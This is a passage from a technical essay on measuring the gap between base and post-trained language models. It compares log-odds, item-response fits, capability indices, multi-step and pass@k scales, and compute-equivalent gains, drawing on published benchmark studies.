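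This example is extreme because it has no questions of medium difficulty. If the questions' log-odds instead follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the same two gains raise the benchmark score from 50% to 78% and then to 93%. The log-odds of the overall score rise by about 1.2 and then 1.4, still well short of 2 but much closer to each other. On a benchmark with a smooth spread of difficulty, the log-odds of the overall score may therefore be good enough for comparing checkpoints, even though they understate the gain on each question. They are less suitable for comparing benchmarks, because they understate the gain more when the spread is wider.

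### Fitting the model question by question

The repair is to estimate the difficulty of each question and then find the ability that best explains the results. If someone knows that half the questions in the first example are at +3 and half at −3 for the base model, they can look for the single rise $\delta$ that would produce the observed score of 63.1%:

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(3+\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-3+\delta) = 0.631,$$

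where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The solution is $\delta$ = 2, which is the true gain.

Hofmann and colleagues did this for models still in pretraining. They used the results of 102 models to estimate a difficulty and a slope for each question in six common benchmarks. They then held those values fixed and estimated the ability of 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models, based on which questions each checkpoint got right and wrong. Their full method also picks questions suited to the checkpoint's current ability, so an early checkpoint gets easier questions than a late one.

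During the last 30% of the pretraining of OLMo2-7B, an open model, its accuracy on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated with no clear trend. But its estimated ability kept rising until the end. A developer looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the base model had stopped improving on this benchmark.

Part of that improvement comes from choosing better questions rather than from changing the scale. Across all six benchmarks, with 500 questions each, Hofmann and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose over training, where 1 means that every checkpoint beats the one before. Accuracy on random questions reached 0.79, ability estimated from random questions reached 0.85, and the full method, which also chooses the questions, reached 0.88. Choosing the questions also reduced the noise between neighbouring checkpoints, whereas changing the scale alone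 left it slightly higher than with accuracy (10.9 against 10.2 on their measure).

Applying this to post-training gaps also requires assuming that question difficulties estimated from base models hold after post-training, since Hofmann and colleagues were studying pretraining and left post-trained models out of the 102. The difficulties may not hold if, for example, some questions were hard mainly because of their format. The method also assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the 102 models answered correctly, so it can't measure fine differences between post-trained models that begin to solve these questions.

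### Logistic curves for whole benchmarks

Developers often publish only the overall score, which rules out fitting each question. The usual alternative is to treat the benchmark as if it were one large question and fit a logistic curve to its scores. Owen (2024) did this with training compute. According to Kearns, Owen found that the most accurate way to predict scores was

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha + \beta \ln C),$$

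where $C$ is the compute used in training, with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds.

Kearns fitted a similar curve to 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, using the number of weights in place of compute. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. These low figures are weak evidence against the logistic shape, because the number of weights doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on or how well its developers post-trained it. Kearns also explained the scores by five underlying factors, and this fitted chance-corrected log-odds better than raw accuracy. A standard measure of misfit fell from 0.088 to 0.062, although such measures are only roughly comparable when the data have been rescaled.

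*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two predicted scores about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.864 and 0.868). On the straight line, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in percentage points until the score reaches a limit. Current data on whole benchmarks therefore don't show that log-odds are better than points in the middle of the range, where a logistic curve is nearly straight. Log-odds have the advantage near the two ends. Tasks that need many correct steps in a row may not follow a logistic curve, as the next section explains.

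### Capability indices

A capability index uses these curves to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $t$ a difficulty $D_t$ and a slope $\alpha_t$, and looked for the values that best fit

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_t(C_m - D_t)\big).$$

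A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because two models can be compared through others that share some benchmarks with each of them. This requires overlap, so Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by setting one old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

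Epoch AI's regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a post-training gain of 10 points would equal about eight months of progress at that rate.

The slopes matter when you use a gap on one benchmark to predict the gap on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two have the same estimated difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The log-odds shifts are 0.8 and 2.1. Applying the WeirdML shift to ARC-AGI would give a predicted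 score of about 43% instead of 72%.

One reason for such differences is that question difficulty varies more in some benchmarks than in others. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive over a narrow range of ability, while a wide spread makes it less sensitive over a broader range. When the spread is smooth, the slope accounts for much of the problem caused by pooling questions, but scores on a benchmark with two separate clusters of difficulty would still not follow a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues used overall scores because many benchmarks lacked available results for individual questions, and they recommend using question-level data in future work.

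Dividing a log-odds shift by the benchmark's slope gives the gain in index points. Index points are the natural candidate for expressing a gap that stays the same across benchmarks, but this works only if a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its index value on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, while several Claude models scored lower than expected on a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern on both. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. Post-training focused on coding would presumably raise coding scores by more index points than other scores, so no conversion between benchmarks would make the gaps equal.

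Hofmann and colleagues found that using a single ability for all six of their benchmarks worked less well than using a separate ability for each. One number may be good enough to rank models that differ as much as GPT-4 and GPT-5, but too crude to predict how much one round of post-training will improve the score on one benchmark.

### Scores of 0% and 100%

A score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity and a score of 100% has log-odds of plus infinity, so any gain from 0% or to 100% is an infinite shift. Once scores are corrected for chance and for the ceiling, a gain from the chance level or to the ceiling is also an infinite shift. Even above 0%, a small error in a low score can change the shift a lot. In METR's test of GPT-4, the base model scored 5% with a margin of ±2 points, so the shift of 2.1 could be anywhere between 1.7 and 2.6.

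The usual fix is the one that the previous section described for ratios, adding half a success and half a failure. With $x$ correct answers out of $n$, the adjusted log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{x+\tfrac12}{n-x+\tfrac12}.$$

Adding half a success and half a failure to the counts removes most of the bias in estimated log-odds when a model can expect a fair number of both. It also pulls every score slightly towards 50%. This barely changes the log-odds for a score of 40 out of 100, but it determines them for a score of 0. A rise from 0% to 20% becomes a shift of 3.9 on a 100-question benchmark and 6.2 on a 1,000-question benchmark. The larger benchmark gives better evidence that the base model's true success rate is very low, but neither shift measures how low. Pulling towards 50% is also a strange assumption for a base model attempting hard agent tasks, where the true rate could be one in ten thousand.

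Epoch AI instead replaces any score below 0.1% with 0.1%, and any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. A rise from 0% to 20% is then a shift of 5.5, regardless of the benchmark's size. These arbitrary limits have little effect on the index, because a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, and those scores largely determine its position. A gap on a single benchmark has no other scores to correct for the limits.

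Question-by-question fits have the same problem, since the best-fitting ability for a model that fails every question is minus infinity. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this by combining the results with a prior assumption about which abilities are plausible. A model that fails every question then gets a low but finite estimate, which depends partly on that assumption.

A lower bound on the shift requires less guesswork. A base model that fails all 100 questions probably has a true success rate below 3%, because at a rate of 3% it would fail all of them only about 5% of the time. Its log-odds are then below −3.5, so a rise to 20% is a shift of at least 2.1, before allowing for uncertainty in the post-trained score. A developer needs easier questions or many more attempts to learn more.

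## Exact match, multi-step tasks and repeated attempts

Item response theory treats each question as a single trial that the model passes or fails. Many benchmarks score a sequence of steps as one result. An exact-match grader accepts a five-digit sum only if every digit is right, and most tests of agents give credit only for the finished task, however many steps it took. Other benchmarks allow many attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Either rule changes how the score responds to an improvement in the model, and therefore which scale could make the gap constant.

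### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task has $k$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $s$ regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then

$$P = s^k.$$

If post-training raises $s$ from 0.90 to 0.95, the effect on the score depends on the length of the task:

| Steps | Base score | Post-trained score | Gain in points | Success ratio | Log-odds shift | Ratio of log success rates |
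|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 | 1.31 | 0.86 | 0.487 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.487 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 0.487 |

The model improved by the same amount in every row, but only the last column stays the same. Since $\ln P = k \ln s$, the number of steps cancels when we divide the logarithm of the post-trained score $a$ by the logarithm of the base score $b$:

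$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln b} = \frac{k \ln 0.95}{k \ln 0.90} = 0.487.$$

In the general formula for a constant gap, this is the scale $g(p) = -\ln(-\ln p)$, on which post-training adds $-\ln 0.487$, or 0.72, at every length. The inverse of the ratio 0.487 is 2.05, so the post-trained model can handle tasks about twice as long as the base model can at the same success rate. For example, it completes 41-step tasks about as often as the base model completes 20-step ones.

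The choice of scale matters a lot when a developer measures the gap on short tasks and applies it to long ones. The base model scores 0.5% on the 50-step tasks. If the developer applies the five-step gap to that score, the predicted post-trained score is 19% using the difference, 0.7% using the success ratio and 1.2% using the log-odds shift, while the correct score is 7.7%.

Comparing checkpoints requires a further assumption, because $s$ rises during pretraining. Suppose post-training halves the error rate per step at every checkpoint, and the benchmark consists of 50-step tasks. As $s$ rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then 0.95, the gain from post-training grows from 0.5 points to 7 and then 21, while the log-odds shift falls from 5.9 to 2.8 and then 1.5. The ratio of log success rates stays nearly constant (0.47, 0.49 and 0.49). When errors are rare, $-\ln s$ is close to the error rate $1-s$,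 so a constant ratio of log success rates means a nearly constant ratio of per-step error rates. A developer who can grade the steps separately could use the ratio of error rates directly.

### When one success is enough

Now suppose the model gets $k$ attempts at a problem and needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem, known as pass@k, is

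$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln(1-P_k) = k\ln(1-p).$$

This is the multi-step formula with successes and failures swapped, so the ratio of log *failure* rates doesn't depend on $k$. If post-training raises $p$ from 5% to 10%, the score rises from 23% to 41% with five attempts, from 64% to 88% with 20, and from 92% to 99.5% with 50. The gains in points and log-odds vary with $k$ and are the same as in the table above. The ratio of log failure rates is always 2.05, so the base model needs about twice as many attempts to match the post-trained one.

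In the first section's example, post-training raises one checkpoint's score from 20% to 50%, and another checkpoint has a base score of 60%. For the second checkpoint, a constant ratio of log success rates predicts a post-trained score of 80%, and a constant ratio of log failure rates predicts 94%. The predictions from the failure ratio, the odds and the difference in points ranged from 75% to 90%.

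### Tasks of uneven difficulty

Both results hold for one task, or for a set of equally hard ones, but fail when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks have 5 steps and half have 50, the same rise in $s$ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the average score from 29.8% to 42.5%. The ratio of log success rates is 0.71 for these averages, although it is 0.487 for every individual task.

With repeated attempts, the ratio for the whole benchmark can fall and then rise as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the base model has a 40% chance per attempt on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest, and that post-training has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts on every problem. The ratio of log failure rates should be 2. Computed from average scores, it is 1.75 with one attempt, 1.14 with ten and 1.59 with a hundred. After ten attempts, both models have solved nearly all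 the easy problems and few of the hard ones, so extra attempts add little and the gap looks small.

Another weakness of the multi-step formula is that it treats steps as independent, which they rarely are. An agent may notice an error and repair it, or misread the instructions at the start and get every later step wrong. Repeated attempts at a given problem are independent if the model starts afresh each time with the same prompt and settings, so the formula for repeated attempts is exact for that problem.

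### Can a metric create a sudden jump?

The formula $P = s^k$ is also central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size. If a grader requires $L$ correct tokens, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power $L$, which stays near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. They concede that tokens are not independent, but find that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the reported jumps.

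"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy appeared to jump with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. Exact-match accuracy also improved smoothly when more test questions were added, which showed that the smallest models' accuracy was low but above chance.

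Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that another researcher had labelled by hand occurred under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an artefact.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the best reply on whole language models. It compares models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and tests them on 12 datasets. On eight, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

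Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics for the two exam benchmarks. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, improved before the threshold but was still no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't explain the threshold on these exams. The evidence is weaker for multi-step work, because they did not report a similar check for the mathematics problems.

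Another reply is that the jump may depend on chance differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition with hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than the ones in training and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump.

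Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU, an exam benchmark, because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored at or above the chance level of 25%. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

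*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities under the kind of continuous internal measurements that Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

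How to interpret the post-training gap depends on why the benchmark score jumps. If exact-match scoring causes the jump, a developer can remove much of it by grading individual steps or using the ratio of log success rates. If the base model crosses a real threshold, the gap below the threshold may be a poor guide to the gap above it, whichever scale is used to express it. If the jump depends on the random seed, a gap measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's, even at the same size. An earlier checkpoint from this year's run is probably a safer guide because it shares the same seed.

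### Sampling until the model succeeds

Changing the metric doesn't help a developer who needs to predict exact-match success itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, and propose keeping the metric but measuring it far more finely. Finer measurement matters most when an ordinary test gives a score of 0%, because that score doesn't show how low the true success rate is.

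Their method, PassUntil, draws answers to a question one at a time until $r$ of them are correct. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of around one in 100,000. This gives many base models that score "0%" a finite position on the log-odds and log-log scales, without the arbitrary half success or 0.1% limit from the previous section. However, it can take a lot of compute, because a question with a success rate of 0.01% needs 10,000 attempts on average for one success.

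The estimate is also too high on average when $r$ is 1. For a true rate of 1%, the average of $1/K$ is 4.7%, and for a true rate of 10% it is 26%. On a set of equally hard questions, a tenfold gain from post-training, from 1% to 10%, would therefore look like a factor of 5.5. For $r$ of 2 or more, the standard correction is to use $(r-1)/(K-1)$.

Hu and colleagues then asked how the measured success rate grows with the number of weights $N$. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of $N$, all at the same speed and towards zero, the success rate $P$ follows

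$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N.$$

Plotting $\ln(-\ln P)$ against $\ln N$ should therefore give a straight line. This is the scale from the multi-step derivation with the sign reversed, so a constant ratio of log success rates would lower the line by the same amount at every $N$.

They fitted such lines to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On the coding test HumanEval, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. This accuracy required a separate curve for each question, because the questions varied in difficulty. A single line through the average scores predicted 6.55%. The near-perfect result was partly luck, since the question-by-question predictions in three other comparisons were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true value. In the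 last of these, the single line did better.

On five of eight tasks that required copying an unusual pattern from examples, progress broke the rule by speeding up as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to judge. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows a straight line on this scale, progress on the whole task either follows one too or slows down, because the step that improves most slowly increasingly limits the overall success rate. The researchers suggest that several internal mechanisms can solve the task and the fastest-growing one takes over, but they call their own test of this superficial.

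PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing scores zero, so it can't be used on multiple-choice tests. The experiments also didn't involve any post-training. They support using the log-log scale to describe how some base-model scores grow with model size, but they don't show whether the gap between base and post-trained models is constant on that scale.

### When the base model overtakes

The number of attempts can change the sign of the gap as well as its size. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. These are their results after 450 training steps, with the gap worked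 out on several scales:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy difference | +18.1 points | −5.2 points |
| Success ratio | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| Log-odds shift | +1.25 | −0.23 |
| Ratio of log failure rates | 3.09 | 0.87 |

The base model's two scores also indicate that its success rate varies widely between problems. If it had a 10.2% chance per attempt on every problem, it would solve practically all of them within 256 attempts. It solved 69.1%, so its success rate on many problems must have been far below the average.

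Such a crossing can happen only if reinforcement learning lowered the model's chance of solving some problems. For any one problem, $1-(1-p)^k$ rises with $p$, so a model that improved on every problem would score higher at every number of attempts. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance on each of two problems, and training raises one to 80% and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt, the average score rises from 10% to 40%. With seven attempts, the base model averages 52%, while the trained model can't get above 50% because it never solves the second problem.

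Yue and colleagues found signs of this pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME24, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On part of a coding benchmark, the counts were 23 and 20, with one problem that only the trained model solved. The trained model's less varied answers don't fully explain the gap, because it still fell behind at large numbers of attempts when Yue and colleagues raised its randomness to match the base model's.

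Lucky guesses could produce the same result. On a four-option test, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed multiple-choice questions from their image-based tests and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, they found sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems the base model had solved, and 23 of 25 for the trained model.

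The paper's summary, that base models consistently score higher at large numbers of attempts, is stronger than some of its own figures support. After only 150 training steps, three of the six reinforcement-learning methods still scored higher than the base model on the 821 problems with 256 attempts, although by at most 0.6 points, or about five problems. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher. The clear deficit on the 821 problems appeared with longer training, as the score fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 66.6% at step 300 and 63.9% at step 450.

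Later work partly supports the finding. The results of *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, described earlier, agree with it for larger models but not for the smallest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts it for standard methods and explains that, because these methods reinforce correct attempts, the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. It argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of training problems, can overcome this limit.

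Not all post-training produces this crossing. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's worked solutions stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually put a model trained that way ahead too.

If the gap changes sign between one attempt and 256, no scale can make it the same at both, because every increasing function $g$ gives a positive gap when the post-trained score is higher and a negative gap when it is lower. The gap may still be constant across checkpoints at a fixed number of attempts, so a developer has to choose that number before measuring.

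The right success rate to report depends on how people will use the model. For someone who asks a medical question once and can't check the answer, it is the one-attempt rate. Someone who can test each output automatically, for instance by running code, can keep trying until one works. For that user, the base model's one-attempt score of 10.2% greatly understates what the model can do, and a forecast that adds the usual post-training gain to a many-attempt base score would be too high.

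## Compute-equivalent multiples

None of the scales so far takes account of how hard it is to raise a score by other means. Ten more points may cost a little extra pretraining on one benchmark and a vast amount on another. METR's idea of counting elicitation gains in "GPTs" was a rough way of allowing for this. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already proposed a more exact unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The calculation has four steps:

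1. Measure the score $b$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score $a$ of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to score $a$.
4. Divide to get the CEG, which is $C'/C$.

Suppose a base model scores 40% and post-training raises its score to 55%. If a base model would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5.

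On a graph of score against the logarithm of pretraining compute, the curve for post-trained models lies above the curve for base models. The accuracy difference is the vertical distance between the curves at $C$. The CEG is the horizontal distance from the post-trained model's point right to the base curve. This distance is a multiple of compute because distances along a logarithmic axis represent ratios.

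The definition requires compute-optimal training, meaning the best balance between the number of weights and the amount of data, because a wasteful run makes compute look less useful than it is. It also requires that the extra compute go to additional general pretraining, not to practice for the benchmark. The resulting multiple applies to one family of models, since another architecture or dataset would give another base curve. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute. More pretraining tends to improve many skills, whereas many enhancements improve only a few.

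To predict a later checkpoint's score from a CEG, a developer multiplies the checkpoint's compute by the CEG and finds the score at that compute on the base curve. This usually means extending the curve past the largest base model anyone has trained. With a CEG of 10, for example, the developer has to estimate the score of a base model with ten times the checkpoint's compute.

### Lower bounds and point estimates

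The third step is the difficult one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to use models that other researchers had published. Where they could, they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger model without the enhancement. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the CEG.

InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is the example closest to modern post-training. On three language benchmarks, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights outscored the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to the number of weights and the CEG was above 130. On many other benchmarks, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement, so the CEG was close to 1.

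The size of a lower bound depends on which models are available to compare. RETRO, a method that lets a model look up similar text while it predicts the next token, is an example. On one dataset, a RETRO model with 172 million weights beat an ordinary model with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million beat an ordinary model with 7.5 billion. These comparisons give lower bounds of 8 and 17 on the gain. The gain may have grown with model size, but a gain of 20 at both sizes would also fit these bounds.

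A single comparison also can't give a bound larger than the ratio between the largest and smallest models tested. Davidson and colleagues got around this limit for human ratings of how well InstructGPT followed instructions. They multiplied a bound of 30 for supervised fine-tuning by a bound of 130 for reinforcement learning, which gives 3,900. They call this result overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning directly optimised for such ratings.

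A point estimate requires an assumption about the shape of the base curve. The simplest is that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by $R$ adds $G$ points and the enhancement adds $g$ points, then

$$\text{CEG} = R^{\,g/G}.$$

Davidson and colleagues applied the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to verifiers, models that pick the best of many candidate solutions. On a mathematics benchmark, training the verifier on feedback about each step of a solution raised the score by about 8 points over training it on final answers alone. With final-answer training, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72% instead of 52%, a gain of 20 points. The 8-point gain is two-fifths of that, so the CEG is $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

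The CEG is sensitive to small changes in the inputs because they appear in an exponent. If the 200-fold increase in compute had added 15 points, the CEG would have been 17, and if it had added 25 points, 5.4. Two scores are also too few to show whether the relationship is a straight line.

### The Minerva estimates

Minerva is a version of Google's language model PaLM, fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers that its developers had cleaned in a way that preserved the mathematical notation. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as the pretraining. This is closer to extra pretraining on specialised text than to training a chat model, but Davidson and colleagues count it as a post-training enhancement. They also considered majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. Their straight-line estimates of the CEG were:

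| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

Direct comparisons between models support the broad pattern. On MATH and OCWCourses, the two hardest benchmarks, Minerva with 8 billion weights outscored PaLM with 540 billion, so the CEG of fine-tuning was at least 67. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, Minerva with 62 billion weights scored slightly below PaLM with 540 billion, so the CEG was below 9. The figure of 1,700 depends on extending a straight line well beyond the largest PaLM model. Davidson and colleagues say some of these estimates seem implausibly high and suspect this extrapolation is the cause.

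A straight-line fit can greatly overstate the CEG when base scores are low. Suppose the true base curve is logistic and base models score 1%, 3.1% and 9.2% at successive tenfold increases in compute. Post-training then raises the largest model's score to 30%. On the logistic curve, a base model would need 18 times the largest model's compute to reach 30%. But a line through the last two base scores rises by only 6.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, so it gives a CEG of about 2,700. Something similar may have happened on MATH.

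Averaging these figures is also risky. The ordinary average of the four fine-tuning estimates is 444, almost all of it due to MATH. The geometric mean, which makes more sense for distances on a logarithmic axis, is 41.

### Flat and falling base curves

A large CEG can mean that post-training helped a lot or that extra pretraining would have helped very little. If base scores barely rise with compute, even a gain of a few points corresponds to a very large multiple. If they don't rise at all, no amount of compute would reach the post-trained score, and the CEG is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for several agent programs that clearly improved performance, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code at any size.

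While using the CEG, Eli and Joel concluded that it has "serious flaws". They point out that it could be infinite on tasks where larger models do worse. They also find it ambiguous for large multiples. Taken literally, a large multiple means that the developer adds chips and changes nothing else, which would soon become wasteful and push the CEG up. If the developer can also change the training method, it is unclear which changes count. They see some value in the CEG for small improvements, but tentatively recommend that future work mostly track raw performance.

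Poorly trained base models also inflate the CEG. Davidson and colleagues estimated from PaLM's results that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, had a CEG of about 9 or more on several benchmarks. But the largest PaLM model had been trained on too little data for its size, so the base curve was flatter than it should have been. When they repeated the estimate with newer models from Anthropic and a different set of eight benchmarks, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. The change of benchmarks may explain some of the drop, since most of the new ones involved less mathematics.

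On the eighth benchmark, Aqua, chain-of-thought prompting improved the score, but the estimate was 0.05, which would equate to a 95% cut in compute. Without the prompting, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to less compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

When models come from different developers, base scores may often fall as compute rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less, while the best scores attainable after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Base models' trouble with answer formats might partly explain the drops. When a curve rises and falls, one score can correspond to several amounts of compute.

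Models trained under one recipe seem to improve more consistently with pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers ten model sizes and 11 pretraining budgets, the largest 1,000 times the smallest. At each size, benchmark performance kept improving with more pretraining. Calculating a CEG from a series like this is much safer than using a collection of public models, although it costs more.

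Finally, researchers may choose benchmarks on which their method looks good. Davidson and colleagues add that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it favors their method, and it favors the method most where extra compute helps least. The highest published CEGs are therefore the most likely to reflect a base curve that rises little with compute.

### The link with log-odds

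The CEG and the log-odds shift are closely related when the base curve is logistic. As in Owen's curve, suppose that the log-odds of a base model's score are $\alpha + \beta \ln C$, so that they rise by $\beta$ for each unit of $\ln C$. If post-training adds a shift of $\delta$, the log-odds become

$$\alpha + \beta \ln C + \delta = \alpha + \beta \ln\!\left(C\,e^{\delta/\beta}\right).$$

The right-hand side is what a base model with $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the compute would get, so

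$$\text{CEG} = e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The same shift therefore corresponds to very different multiples depending on the slope:

| Slope $\beta$ | Effect of 10 times the compute on the odds | CEG for a shift of 1 | CEG for a shift of 1.39 (odds × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | × 1.6 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | × 1.26 | about 22,000 | about 1 million |

A slope of about 0.5 is realistic for at least one benchmark. Eli and Joel collected scores on the coding test HumanEval that rose from 6.4% for a small open model to an average of 79% for GPT-4, which used roughly 3,300 times the compute. Those two scores alone give a slope of 0.49 per unit of $\ln C$. Their logistic fit to all the models has a slope of 1.16. If that is per tenfold increase in compute, it equals about 0.5 per unit of $\ln C$, which matches. However, the models came from different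 developers and the strongest ones were already post-trained, so this isn't a pure base curve.

The GPT-4 average combines four published scores, which range from 67% to 87%. The lowest score gives a slope of 0.42 and the highest gives 0.57, so the CEG for a log-odds shift of 1 could be anywhere from about 6 to 11. The range is much wider when the curve is flat. If the slope is estimated at 0.1, an error of 20% in either direction means the CEG for the same shift could be anywhere from about 4,000 to 270,000.

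On a single benchmark with a logistic base curve, a constant log-odds shift is equivalent to a constant CEG. If post-training adds 1.39 to the log-odds at every checkpoint and the slope is 0.5, the CEG is 16 at every checkpoint. In the first section's example, this shift again predicts that the later checkpoint will go from 60% to 86%.

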